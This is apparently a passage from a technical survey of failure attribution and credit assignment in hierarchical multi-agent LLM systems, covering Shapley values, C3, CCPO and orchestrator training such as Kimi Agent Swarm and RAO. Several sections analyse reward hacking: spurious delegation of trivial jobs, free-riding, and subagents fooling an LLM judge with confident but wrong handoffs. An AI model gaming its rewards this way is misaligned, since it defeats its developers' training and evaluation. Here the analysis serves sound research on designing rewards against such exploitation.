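Searching the tree level by level reduces the number of candidates to compare. The method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) first looks for the faulty subtask, then the agent, then the step. In the 100-worker tree, this could mean comparing ten branches, then ten workers, then 30 steps, for a total of 50 candidates. But a wrong choice near the top sends the search into the wrong branch. If each of the three choices is right 80% of the time, the search succeeds only 51% of the time.

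The most consequential errors are often the hardest to find. Magentic-One's failures were concentrated in the early steps, where the orchestrator plans and assigns the work. Chen, Wang and colleagues divided its runs into thirds and found that attribution identified the right step for 8% of the errors in the first third, 19% in the middle and 52% in the last. A bad plan may look reasonable until a worker fails much later, and the worker's failure is easier to see than the flaw in the plan.

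Even methods designed for trees are less accurate on longer and more realistic logs. On a set of real-world failures from the LongRCA benchmark, DuoTrace raised CORRECT's step accuracy from 9.4% to 22.9%, so it still identified the wrong step in more than three quarters of runs.

A large tree is also likely to contain several errors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a set of 143 logs, 81.1% of which contained more than one error, with an average of four per log. If the payment move both charges paused customers and sends 20-cent refunds, a replay that corrects only one fault will probably still fail because of the other. Replaying one correction at a time may then reveal no decisive error. In the same paper, replay verified a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks.

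A failure can also have more than one decisive mistake. Changing the unit used by either the history worker or the refunds worker would prevent the 20-cent refund, so both mistakes are decisive. Choosing the earlier one would be arbitrary, because the workers ran in parallel and the blame would fall on whichever finished first. The definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues use avoids this problem by assuming that only one agent acts at a time. Replaying a parallel branch also requires restoring whatever the other branch had done by that point, such as changes to shared files.

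*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another case, in which many reasonable actions combine to cause harm and no single step is decisive. It concludes that only the whole group of agents can be held responsible in such cases. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead estimates how much each step contributed, including through its interactions with other steps. This is similar to the credit assignment problem in training.

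### What the logs have to record

Many logs contain only what agents wrote, not what they read. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from such logs. They used TraceElephant, their own set of 220 failures, to test how missing information affects attribution. With complete logs, their best method that didn't use replay found the right step 30% of the time. This fell to 23% without the description of the system and its agents, 19% without the inputs to each step, and 17% without either.

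For a hierarchy, the log also has to preserve the connections between agents. Zhang proposes recording every creation of a subagent, delegation, message, tool call, return, combination of results and decision to stop. For the paused subscriptions, a useful log would contain:

| What to record | What it would tell the developer |
|---|---|
| Everything each agent received, including its brief | Whether the worker saw the pause dates |
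| Every output and tool call, with its settings and result | How the worker selected the subscriptions |
| Each agent's parent, model, instructions and tools | Which brief led to which work, and who was responsible for testing renewals |
| Each handoff and what the orchestrator did with it | That the sub-orchestrator accepted the worker's result |
| The state of the code and data before important steps | What to restore for a replay |

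The harness is the natural place to collect this evidence, because each agent's context holds only part of it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, software between the agents and their models recorded every request and response without changing the agents. Before testing a correction, Canale and Soulis checked that replaying the recorded actions reproduced every observation exactly. Otherwise, a different outcome might have come from a badly restored state rather than from the correction.

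A model's diagnosis is only a proposal, even when the log is complete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording the diagnosis separately from the final attribution, which a person signs, though an automatic label may be enough for sorting minor failures. Several models can misread a log in the same way, so their agreement doesn't prove that a diagnosis is correct.

Developers should also keep the logs of runs that appear to have succeeded. The payment move would have finished without an error message, and the shop owner might not learn about the problem with paused subscriptions until customers complained about being charged.

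## Measuring what each agent contributed to a result

To train agents, a developer needs a score for each of them in every run, including the successful ones. In a hierarchy, this credit assignment has to divide the credit in three ways:

- Across time, between the steps that mattered and the rest. The history worker might take 50 steps on the payment move and spoil the refunds with just one, by copying the old amounts without checking their unit.
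- Across agents, such as the history worker and the refunds worker, whose results only work together.
- Across levels, between a worker and the orchestrator that created it and wrote its brief.

### Why one shared reward teaches poorly

The simplest method gives every agent the reward of the whole run. On average, this rewards the right behavior. If checking units makes the payment move more likely to succeed, successful runs will contain more unit checks than failed ones, and training will eventually reinforce the checking. But this can take a huge number of runs, because everything else in a run also affects the reward.

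Suppose each decision in a run goes right half the time, and the reward is the number of decisions that go right. One decision then changes the reward by one point. In a run of 101 decisions, luck in the other 100 typically shifts the reward by 5 points (one standard deviation), and in a run of 1,601 decisions, by 20 points. Averaging out noise four times as large takes 16 times as many runs. The longer run is similar in length to the 1,500 steps that Moonshot reports for its Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm.

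Real decisions are neither independent nor equally important, so this is only a rough guide. Zhang argues that each decision's effect gets harder to distinguish as runs get longer, but gives no general rate because the rate depends on the task and the baseline. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a later survey of credit assignment, describes a possible symptom. In the RAGEN project, agents trained with one reward per run settled into repeating the same safe actions.

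A shared reward also allows free-riding. If one agent solves the problem and its partner writes filler, both receive the same positive signal, so training reinforces the filler. Subtracting a baseline makes some of these signals negative, and over many runs the positive and negative signals roughly cancel. Even then, the idle agent learns nothing useful as long as its partner succeeds without it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some pairs of models, one agent did better alone than with its partner. With a shared reward, the harmful partner still gets credit whenever the pair succeeds.

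### Removing an agent or changing its action

Wolpert and Tumer described difference rewards in 2001, long before LLM agents. In its simplest form, the difference reward of agent $i$ is

$$D_i = R(\text{whole team}) - R(\text{team without agent } i)$$

where $R$ is the reward. Suppose the payment move earns 1 if refunds work and 0 otherwise. If the history worker converts the amounts correctly, its difference reward is 1, because refunds would fail without the payment history. The refunds worker also gets 1, so the two scores add up to twice the reward. That's fine for training, where each agent only needs to know whether it helped, but these scores can't serve as shares of the result.

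A developer may instead want to know whether an agent chose well among the things it could have done. COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, measures this. Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2018. It compares the agent's action with the average over all its possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose them:

$$A_i = Q(a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a')\, Q(a', a_{-i})$$

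Here $a_i$ is the action agent $i$ took, $a_{-i}$ are the other agents' actions, $\pi_i(a')$ is the probability that agent $i$ would have chosen $a'$, and $Q$ is the expected reward.

Suppose the history worker writes amounts in cents 70% of the time and in dollars 30%, and the refund code expects cents. The expected reward is 1 for cents and 0 for dollars, so the average is 0.7. Choosing cents has a credit of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and dollars has a credit of 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. The difference reward for choosing dollars would be 0, because the move fails with or without a history in dollars.

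COMA gets $Q$ from a critic, a separate model that learns to predict rewards. This avoids extra runs, but the credit is only as accurate as the critic's predictions. COMA also needs a list of possible actions. An LLM's action is a whole message, and *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can sample alternative messages but can't list them all.

### Shapley values

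Difference rewards can be misleading when agents can replace each other. Suppose worker A converts the payment history, while B and C each write a complete, working version of the refund code. The task succeeds if A and at least one of the other two succeed. Removing A makes the task fail, so A gets a reward of 1. Removing only B or only C changes nothing, because the other's code still works, so each gets 0. A developer who removed both because of these zeros would make the task fail.

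The Shapley value, from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the team could have formed. Here there are six:

| Order of joining | Agent whose arrival makes the move succeed |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A makes the difference in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. For a set $N$ of $n$ agents, the general formula is

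$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the reward that the agents in $S$ would earn by themselves, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those agents join before agent $i$.

The Shapley values of a team's agents add up to the team's reward minus the reward of an empty team. Agents with interchangeable contributions get equal values, and an agent that never changes the result gets zero. These properties make Shapley values suitable for dividing a result among agents, such as when a developer wants to know where the value of a large system comes from.

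Difference rewards are better than Shapley values for deciding whether to remove one particular agent. If C's code always worked, the team would lose no reward without B, even though B's Shapley value is 1/6. If C failed in 20% of runs and B never did, B's average difference reward would be 0.2, which is how much reward the team would lose on average without B as a backup.

Shapley values take far more runs to compute than difference rewards. For a team of nine agents, difference rewards need one extra run per agent, while exact Shapley values need results for all $2^9 = 512$ possible teams. The earlier tree of 111 agents has about $2.6 \times 10^{33}$ possible teams. Developers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which agents could join the team, but 100 orders of nine agents can still take up to 900 runs. Both methods also need repeated runs of the same team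 because LLM agents behave differently from run to run.

The formula also assumes a fixed list of agents and a definite reward for every possible team, which is a problem when an orchestrator creates agents during the run. The code sub-orchestrator created the refunds worker and wrote its brief, so it's unclear what a team with the worker but without the sub-orchestrator would do. If the developer removes the worker instead, the sub-orchestrator may create a replacement or write the code itself, and the worker's value depends on whether the rules allow this. Zhang lists a version of Shapley values for such changing teams as an open problem. A developer can treat the agents that appeared in one run as a fixed team, but still has to decide what each smaller team would do.

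### CCPO: removing the agent

The method of Li and colleagues, CCPO, applies difference rewards to a pair of language models. One agent, the Thinker, writes out some reasoning about a math problem, and the other, the Solver, reads it and gives the answer. To score the Thinker, the system also has the Solver answer without any help:

$$\Delta_{\text{Thinker}} = R_{\text{together}} - R_{\text{Solver alone}}$$

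If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the Thinker gets 1 when only the pair succeeds, 0 when its reasoning makes no difference and −1 when only the lone Solver succeeds, so it isn't rewarded for free-riding. The same comparison doesn't work for the Solver because there would be no answer without it. CCPO instead trains the Solver on a combination of the pair's result and the lone Solver's result.

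The main baseline was a shared reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of competition problems:

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

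All four models gained on MATH500, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 points, and a score of 75% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points. Each AMC23 problem is worth 2.5 points, so the large changes there come from only four to six problems. Li and colleagues trained each version once, and CCPO used extra computation for the comparison runs. With a different training algorithm, CCPO raised one model's MATH500 score from 57.8% to 59.2% but lowered another's from 87.0% to 84.4%. These results are only weak evidence that CCPO beats a shared reward, even in a team of two.

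Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent also changes what later agents read, so the comparison measures the value of having the agent there rather than that of its particular message. This matters most when comparing credit between agents. In training, subtracting the Solver's unaided result doesn't change which of the Thinker's messages score higher, because that result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. Li and colleagues prove that this subtraction leaves the average direction of training unchanged, though it can make individual updates more or less noisy. Their system then rescales the credit, which the proof doesn't cover.

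### C3: replacing the message

C3, the method of Chen and colleagues, keeps every agent and replaces one message at a time. It returns to a point in the run, has the agent write several alternative messages, and lets the rest of the team continue from each one to the end. If every alternative gets the same number of continuations, the credit for message $j$ is

$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j} \hat{Q}_k$$

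where $n$ is the number of alternatives and $\hat{Q}_j$ is the average reward of the runs that continue from message $j$. This is similar to COMA, but with a sample of messages instead of a complete list and with actual runs instead of a critic's predictions.

In the main training experiment, a Reasoner wrote two plans for each math problem, and an Actor wrote four answers to each plan. Suppose three of the answers to the first plan are right, but only one of the answers to the second. The plans average 0.75 and 0.25, so they get credits of +0.5 and −0.5. Each answer's credit is its score minus the average score of the other three answers to the same plan. A right answer to the first plan therefore gets 1 − 2/3 = +1/3, while the only right answer to the second gets 1 − 0 = +1, so the Actor earns more credit for a right answer to the worse plan. Because C3 reuses the plans, it generates 10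 messages per problem, whereas eight separate runs would generate 16.

Running alternative plans gave much better credit estimates than predicting their results with a trained critic. Chen and colleagues ranked four plans by the results of four continuations each, then compared that ranking with one based on 16 fresh continuations per plan. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For a critic trained on the same kind of data, it was only 0.29. Two rankings based on 16 continuations per plan had a correlation of 0.73, so four continuations did nearly as well as 16.

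That was with two agents. The amount of random noise in a credit score doesn't depend directly on the number of agents. For $n$ alternatives with $c$ continuations each, its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n}{c(n-1)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward once the message is fixed. With four alternatives, four continuations each and a 50% chance of success, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.29. But if the choice of message hardly affects the result, even modest noise can hide the difference. Chen and colleagues tested this on the first decision in six workflows. They ranked the alternatives twice, each time using half of the continuations, and measured how well the two rankings agreed:

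| Workflow | Agreement between the two rankings | Variance in the messages' true value | Variance from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents in a chain | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Three agents in a chain | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Five agents in a chain | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
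| Ten agents in a chain | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

In the chain of ten, the two rankings were practically unrelated. By the paper's formula, matching the reliability of the two-agent chain would take roughly 200 continuations per alternative instead of four. This is partly because of the chain's length and partly because its first agent only restates the problem, so different versions of its message are worth almost the same. An orchestrator's first decision usually matters much more, so credit for it might be more reliable in a workflow of the same length.

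Chen and colleagues compared training with C3 to training with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same credit, and with MAPPO, which uses a critic. All three methods trained Qwen3-4B with eight final answers per problem. With messages limited to 512 tokens, C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, MAGRPO 74.5% and MAPPO 69.3%, averaged over five training runs each. On three other benchmarks, C3's lead over MAGRPO could have been due to chance.

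C3's lead on MATH500 nearly disappeared when the message limit was raised from 512 to 2,048 tokens. The untrained model then scored 88.5%, MAPPO 88.9%, MAGRPO 89.0% and C3 89.5%, though MAGRPO later became unstable and fell to 1.9%. Much of C3's 8-point lead with the shorter limit may come from learning to finish an answer in 512 tokens, because even the untrained model did better with 2,048 tokens than any model trained with 512. The saving in computation is clearer, since with the longer limit C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO.

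Like the replays that developers use to diagnose failures, C3 is reliable only if the harness can restore everything that affects the rest of the run, except for anything random. The harness can draw random values again, which adds noise to the credit but no bias.

### SHARP, Dr. MAS and a small field

SHARP applies Shapley values to language-model teams. According to Zhang's credit-assignment survey, it estimates each agent's share of the credit from a sample of possible teams, then adds this to the team's reward and a reward for good tool use. On average, SHARP improved on single-agent baselines by 23.7% and on multi-agent ones by 14.1%. Because it combines three kinds of reward, these figures don't show how much the Shapley part contributed. SHARP also assumes a fixed set of agents.

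Dr. MAS solves a different problem, which arises when a system compares every agent's rewards with one common average. Suppose a search agent works mostly on hard questions and succeeds in 20% of its runs, while a coding agent succeeds in 80%. If both contribute the same number of runs, the common average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The search agent then gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, so training penalizes 80% of its runs. Over enough runs these excess penalties cancel, but until then they make training unstable.

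Dr. MAS compares each agent with its own average instead:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in agent $i$'s runs. For the search agent these are 0.2 and 0.4, so it gets +2 for a success and −0.5 for a failure, which average out to zero. Zhang reports a 5.6% gain on math problems, averaged over 16 attempts each, and stable training where the standard method failed to converge. But Dr. MAS doesn't measure contributions. A free-rider still gets a positive signal whenever its partner succeeds.

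Few methods deal with teams. The credit-assignment survey covers work up to July 2026 and classifies only four of its 56 core methods as multi-agent: SHARP, Dr. MAS, M-GRPO and MAPPA. Including C3 and CCPO, which it lists under methods for agents in general, would bring the total to six. Zhang's May 2026 survey specifically targeted work on multi-agent systems. Of its 84 entries, 23 have their most detailed signal at the level of individual agents, eight at the orchestrator level and two at the message level.

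### When the missing alternative is a run without the subagent

An orchestrator also needs credit for deciding to create a subagent. Zhang's May survey argues that ordinary runs can't provide it. If the orchestrator delegates and the run succeeds, the run contains no information about what would have happened without the subagent. The quantity to estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid G, \text{delegate}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid G, \text{don't delegate}]$$

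where $G$ is everything that has happened in the run so far. Each run provides a result for only one of the two terms.

Comparing runs with and without delegation can give a wrong estimate of delegation's effect, because the runs may also differ in other ways, such as task difficulty. Suppose an orchestrator delegates only hard tasks, with a 60% success rate, and does easy tasks itself, with a 90% success rate. Delegation appears to lower success by 30 percentage points. But if the orchestrator would have succeeded on only 40% of the hard tasks by itself, delegation raises success on them by 20 points.

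More data doesn't help if the log omits whatever the decision depended on. Zhang's later survey proves that in such cases, even the direction of the effect can be impossible to determine. Suppose half the files are large, the orchestrator delegates exactly those, every run succeeds, and the log doesn't record file sizes. Two explanations would produce the same logs. Perhaps the large files would have failed without a subagent, so delegation was valuable. Or perhaps they would have succeeded either way, and delegating the small files would have made those fail.

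Running both branches from the same point answers the question, within limits. The later survey shows that the average difference between the branches is unbiased if the harness restores the same state for both and treats them alike from then on. For a decision at the start of a task, a developer may not need to restore anything, because training often runs the same task several times and an orchestrator that only sometimes delegates will produce both branches. This is consistent with Zhang's argument, which applies only when one branch is missing. Later in a task, separate runs rarely reach the same state, so the harness has to save the state and try both choices from there.

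C3 already does this for messages, and a decision to delegate can be treated as a message. But C3 hasn't been tested on delegation decisions, because all six of its test workflows had fixed agents. As of May 4, 2026, Zhang had found no method that assigned credit to a decision not to create a subagent.

The developer also has to specify what "without the subagent" means. The orchestrator might do the work itself, give it to an existing agent or skip it. If the task succeeds 60% of the time when the orchestrator delegates, 40% when it does the work itself and 10% when it skips the work, the subagent adds 20 percentage points compared with the orchestrator doing the work and 50 compared with skipping it. The natural choice of baseline for training is whatever the orchestrator would otherwise have done. The subagent's measured contribution also changes as the agents learn, because delegation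 becomes more valuable as the subagent improves.

The number of runs needed also limits this method. Measuring a 20-point effect with a standard error of half its size takes about 50 runs of each branch, and a 5-point effect takes about 800. Training can use much rougher estimates because it averages them over many tasks, but each branch may still involve dozens of agents, so it makes sense to reserve this method for decisions that affect a large part of the tree.

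Zhang's May survey also warns that combining several measures of credit can reward the same contribution twice, once for the subagent's work and again for the decision to delegate it. Scoring each decision by how much it changes the expected result avoids this. Suppose the orchestrator delegates half the time, so its average chance of success at the start is 50%:

| Decision | Chance of success afterwards | Credit |
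|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator delegates | 60% | +10 points |
| It writes a brief that specifies cents | 80% | +20 points |
| The worker gets the conversion right | 100% | +20 points |

The credits add up to 50 points, which equals the rise from 50% to 100%. If the worker gets the conversion wrong, it receives −80 points, but the orchestrator keeps its 30 because its decisions were good even though the run failed. Anything outside the agents' control, such as an outage at the payment provider, needs its own line in the table so that no agent is blamed for it.

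## Training orchestrators and the agents below them

A developer who can measure credit still has to decide which agents should learn from it. If all nine agents in the payment move learn at once, each has to adapt to others that keep changing. If only some of them learn, the rest keep their faults. Developers have tried at least four answers:

- Moonshot trained only the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm and left the subagents as they were.
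- M-GRPO trains an orchestrator and its subagents together, as two separate models.
- Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO) trains one model that fills every position in the tree, and scores each agent on its own task.
- Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents (SERA) also trains that model to write the criteria for judging the work it delegates.

Agent Swarm and M-GRPO have a single layer of workers below the orchestrator. Only RAO and SERA train sub-orchestrators.

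### Training only the orchestrator

The Kimi team's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), says that Moonshot trained only Agent Swarm's orchestrator, while the subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model. The orchestrator received their handoffs in the same way as the results of its tool calls. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares training only the orchestrator to a football team training only its coach. The Kimi team says it kept the subagents fixed because the final result is a poor guide to each subagent's work and because training all the agents together can be unstable.

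When only the orchestrator is trained, a history worker that never checks units won't become more careful, but the orchestrator can learn to state the unit in every brief. This only works for facts the orchestrator has. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) uses the same arrangement in medicine, where a supervisor learns which specialist agents to consult while the specialists stay fixed.

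The orchestrator's reward in Agent Swarm has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ is the rate at which subagents finish their subtasks. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training.

The two extra terms address opposite problems. An orchestrator that delegates badly at first may get more reward by working alone, and then it never learns to delegate well. The Kimi team calls this serial collapse, and $r_{\text{parallel}}$ counters it. But a reward for creating subagents encourages spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task usefully. $r_{\text{finish}}$ is meant to make this less rewarding.

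It doesn't remove the incentive completely. Suppose both weights are 0.2 and each term runs from 0 to 1. An orchestrator that works alone and fails the task earns 0. If it instead hands out many trivial jobs that all get finished, it earns 0.4 for the same failure. The main protection is that the weights shrink during training, so that by the end only the final result counts.

The team also limited the length of runs, but it counted steps in an unusual way. It divided a run into stages, in each of which the orchestrator either uses a tool or starts a group of parallel subagents. The length of the run is

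$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

where $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, usually one, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number that subagent $i$ takes. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts. If three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage costs 1 + 30 = 31. Splitting the longest job into two parallel jobs of 15 steps lowers the cost to 16. Adding more subagents with short jobs changes nothing.

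This gives the orchestrator an incentive to balance work across subagents, but not to reduce the total amount of work. A hundred subagents that all repeat the same 30-step search still count as only 31 critical steps. That fits a product designed for speed, and Moonshot AI warns customers that a swarm task uses several times as many credits as an ordinary agent task.

The training tasks encouraged delegation too. Many required searching many independent sources, reading long documents or downloading files in bulk, which one agent could hardly finish within its step limit. None of the prompts included instructions to work in parallel. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training.

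On broad searches, Agent Swarm achieved an F1 score of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5. F1 combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that are listed. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of training the orchestrator from the effect of having subagents at all.

Later Kimi models made the swarm larger, but Moonshot still describes the training in the same way. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, raised the maximum number of subagents from 100 to 300 and the maximum number of steps from 1,500 to 4,000. Moonshot's K2.6 guide to Agent Swarm describes frozen subagents, and its newer help page, *Agent Swarm*, still describes training only the orchestrator. But these are general descriptions of Agent Swarm, and Moonshot hasn't disclosed how K2.6's training differed from K2.5's. Moonshot AI's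 *Kimi K3* (2026), which announces the next model, mentions an analysis of gravitational waves with more than 20 simultaneous subagents but doesn't explain how the model learned to manage them. According to Diogenes's *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on the model's technical report, Moonshot first used reinforcement learning to train nine expert versions of K3 for different domains and levels of effort, then trained one model to imitate them all.

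### Training the orchestrator and subagents as separate models

Frozen subagents are simpler to work with, but they don't improve. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained both a main agent, which plans and writes the answer, and a subagent, which searches the web and reads pages. They compared this with keeping the subagent frozen. Both agents started as copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, and then developed separately.

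M-GRPO extends Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO runs each task several times and scores each run by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. In M-GRPO, the main agent's reward depends mostly on whether the final answer is correct. The subagent's reward is

$$0.1 \times \text{format} + 0.4 \times \text{final answer correct} + 0.5 \times \text{judge's score for the subtask}$$

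or 0 if its output has an invalid format. A subagent that does perfect work in a failed run therefore earns 0.6, while one that contributes nothing to a successful run earns 0.5. If the weights of 0.4 and 0.5 were the other way round, the free-rider would earn more than the good worker. On the other hand, with no weight on the final answer, the subagent could learn to please the judge with work that doesn't help.

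Hong and colleagues call this balance crucial for those reasons, but they don't report an experiment that varies it. The subagent can still gain from a persuasive but wrong handoff, because fooling the judge can yield up to half of the maximum reward. Advani's tests on customer-service logs showed that judges can take a confident closing statement as evidence of success.

Another difficulty is that the main agent runs once per attempt, while the subagent may run any number of times. M-GRPO trains on eight subagent runs per attempt. If the main agent delegated twice, the method fills the other six places with random copies of those two runs. If it delegated twelve times, the method drops four runs at random. This keeps attempts with many delegations from dominating training, but a subagent run from an attempt with two delegations then counts about four times as much as one from an attempt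 with eight.

The subagent's runs also differ in difficulty. M-GRPO compares each run with the average for the same question, so a run that looked up an address may appear better than one that traced a supply chain. *HiMAC* (2026) avoids this in a system where one model writes a plan and then carries it out. It trains planning by comparing the results of different plans, and execution by running a single plan several times, so that any difference in reward comes from how well the model carried out the plan. In a large tree, though, repeating every subtask this way would take many extra runs.

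On three benchmarks of web research and general assistance, training both the main agent and the subagent beat training only the main agent throughout the second stage of training, which used hard questions. Training only the main agent earned higher rewards than training a single agent, but the multi-agent system trained on 64 processors and the single agent on 32, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of delegation. Hong and colleagues present the gains as curves rather than final scores. The comparison between trained and frozen subagents is cleaner, because both versions had the same structure and starting point. It suggests that freezing subagents lowers performance somewhat, at least when there is only one kind of subagent. Moonshot's concerns about credit and stability may matter more with a hundred subagents.

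### One model at every level

RAO, the method of Gandhi and colleagues, uses the same model for the root, the sub-orchestrators and the workers. Every agent in the tree provides training examples, and what the model learns as a worker can help it as an orchestrator. The reward for an agent with task $X$ is

$$R(X) = s(X) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C(X)|}\sum_{c \in C(X)} s(c)$$

where $s$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, though it can also take values in between, and $C(X)$ is the set of subtasks that the agent delegated directly. The second term is a bonus for delegating tasks that subagents can complete. It is zero for an agent that delegates nothing. With $\lambda = 0.4$, an agent that succeeds and has three successful subagents out of four earns 1 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 1.3.

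The bonus uses the success rate because a bonus for each success is easy to exploit. With a bonus of 0.4 per success, an agent could earn a reward of 5 by completing its task and creating ten subagents for trivial jobs. When Gandhi and colleagues trained a model with such a bonus, the number of subagents grew out of control, and the model's success rate fell sharply after about 40 training steps.

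An agent can exploit the success rate too, though it gains less. An agent that solves its task alone earns a reward of 1. If it first delegates one trivial job, it earns 1.4, which is more than the 1.3 for a genuine attempt to split a hard task four ways. More trivial jobs add nothing, because the rate is already 100%. Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus on only one of their three main benchmarks and set $\lambda$ to 0 on the others, where the untrained model already delegated enough.

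RAO uses the baseline from the earlier example, the root's average reward in the other attempts, for every agent in the tree. With a shared reward, a checkout worker that did its job perfectly in a failed payment move got an advantage of −1/3. Under RAO without the bonus, this worker's advantage is its own reward of 1 minus the baseline of 1/3, or +2/3, while a worker that failed gets −1/3. The baseline doesn't bias training, because the other attempts run independently of this one, but it can be noisy because it doesn't account for how hard the worker's subtask was.

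RAO also has to prevent the lower levels from dominating. Suppose a batch contains 8 runs by root agents, 24 by agents at depth 1 and 96 at depth 2. Without weighting, three quarters of the training signal would come from depth 2. RAO gives each run at depth $d$ the weight

$$w_d = \frac{N}{(D+1)\,N_d}$$

where $N$ is the number of runs in the batch, $N_d$ the number at depth $d$ and $D$ the greatest depth. Here the weights are 5.33, 1.78 and 0.44, so each level contributes a third of the total. The same formula can give a rare run too much influence. If only one agent in a batch worked at depth 3, its run would weigh as much as all eight root runs together.

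Gandhi and colleagues compared models trained this way with models trained as single agents:

| Benchmark | Model size | Single agent | RAO | Seconds, single agent | Seconds, RAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, all tasks | 4 billion | 73% | 96% | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| TextCraft-Synth, hard tasks | 4 billion | 20% | 88% | 180.0 | 73.3 |
| Oolong-Real | 30 billion | 0.203 | 0.320 | 12.6 | 175.4 |
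| DeepDive | 4 billion | 24% | 40% | 13.3 | 233.0 |

The times are averages over tasks where both methods had some success.

TextCraft-Synth is a crafting game in which making one item may require making several others first. RAO's model and the single agent both trained only on medium tasks, which need chains of four to six crafting levels, whereas hard tasks need seven to nine. RAO's model had a maximum depth of 6 in training but went deeper when the tests allowed it. With a context window of only 8,000 tokens, it solved 95% of all tasks, compared with 24% for the single agent.

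Oolong-Real tests question answering over very long transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* games and is scored from 0 to 1. The single agent could read at most 32,000 tokens during training, while the shortest transcripts had about 55,000, so it learned to search them with simple text matching. RAO's model learned to pass chunks of the transcripts to a single layer of subagents. The gain shows that delegation can work around a short context window, but a single agent trained with a longer window would have been a stronger baseline.

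DeepDive contains research questions in which each search depends on the one before. RAO used 28 times as many tokens on these questions and was about 18 times slower, because only 1.6% of its delegations ran in parallel, compared with 84% in the crafting game. It answered eight more of the 50 questions correctly, but with so few questions, the gain could be partly luck.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether a single agent could match RAO's model if it had more attempts. They gave it 25 attempts at each crafting task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The single agent solved 48% of the hard tasks, compared with 88% for one attempt by RAO's model, which took about half as many steps. On Oolong-Real, the best of 25 attempts scored 0.291, compared with 0.320 for RAO's model. This is much better evidence for trained delegation than a comparison of single attempts, because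 the single agent used more computation and was scored on its best attempt.

On hard crafting-game tasks that both methods solved, the single agent used 8.6 million tokens on average and RAO's model used 1.2 million, about six sevenths fewer. The difference in cost is smaller because nearly all of the single agent's tokens are resent history, which providers can store and charge for at a lower rate. At the prices Moonshot AI lists for Kimi K3, the two would cost about $2.97 and $1.93, so delegation would save about a third.

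In a shorter training experiment on the crafting game, Gandhi and colleagues also tested how much the separate rewards and the weighting contribute:

| Reward for subagents | Weighted by depth | Not weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Their own success | 89% | 75% |
| The root's reward | 79% | 61% |

Each change helped by itself, and the two together raised success by 28 points. Training for delegation made little difference on easy tasks. When the job was to find one email in an inbox, RAO's model learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

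### Learning to judge delegated work

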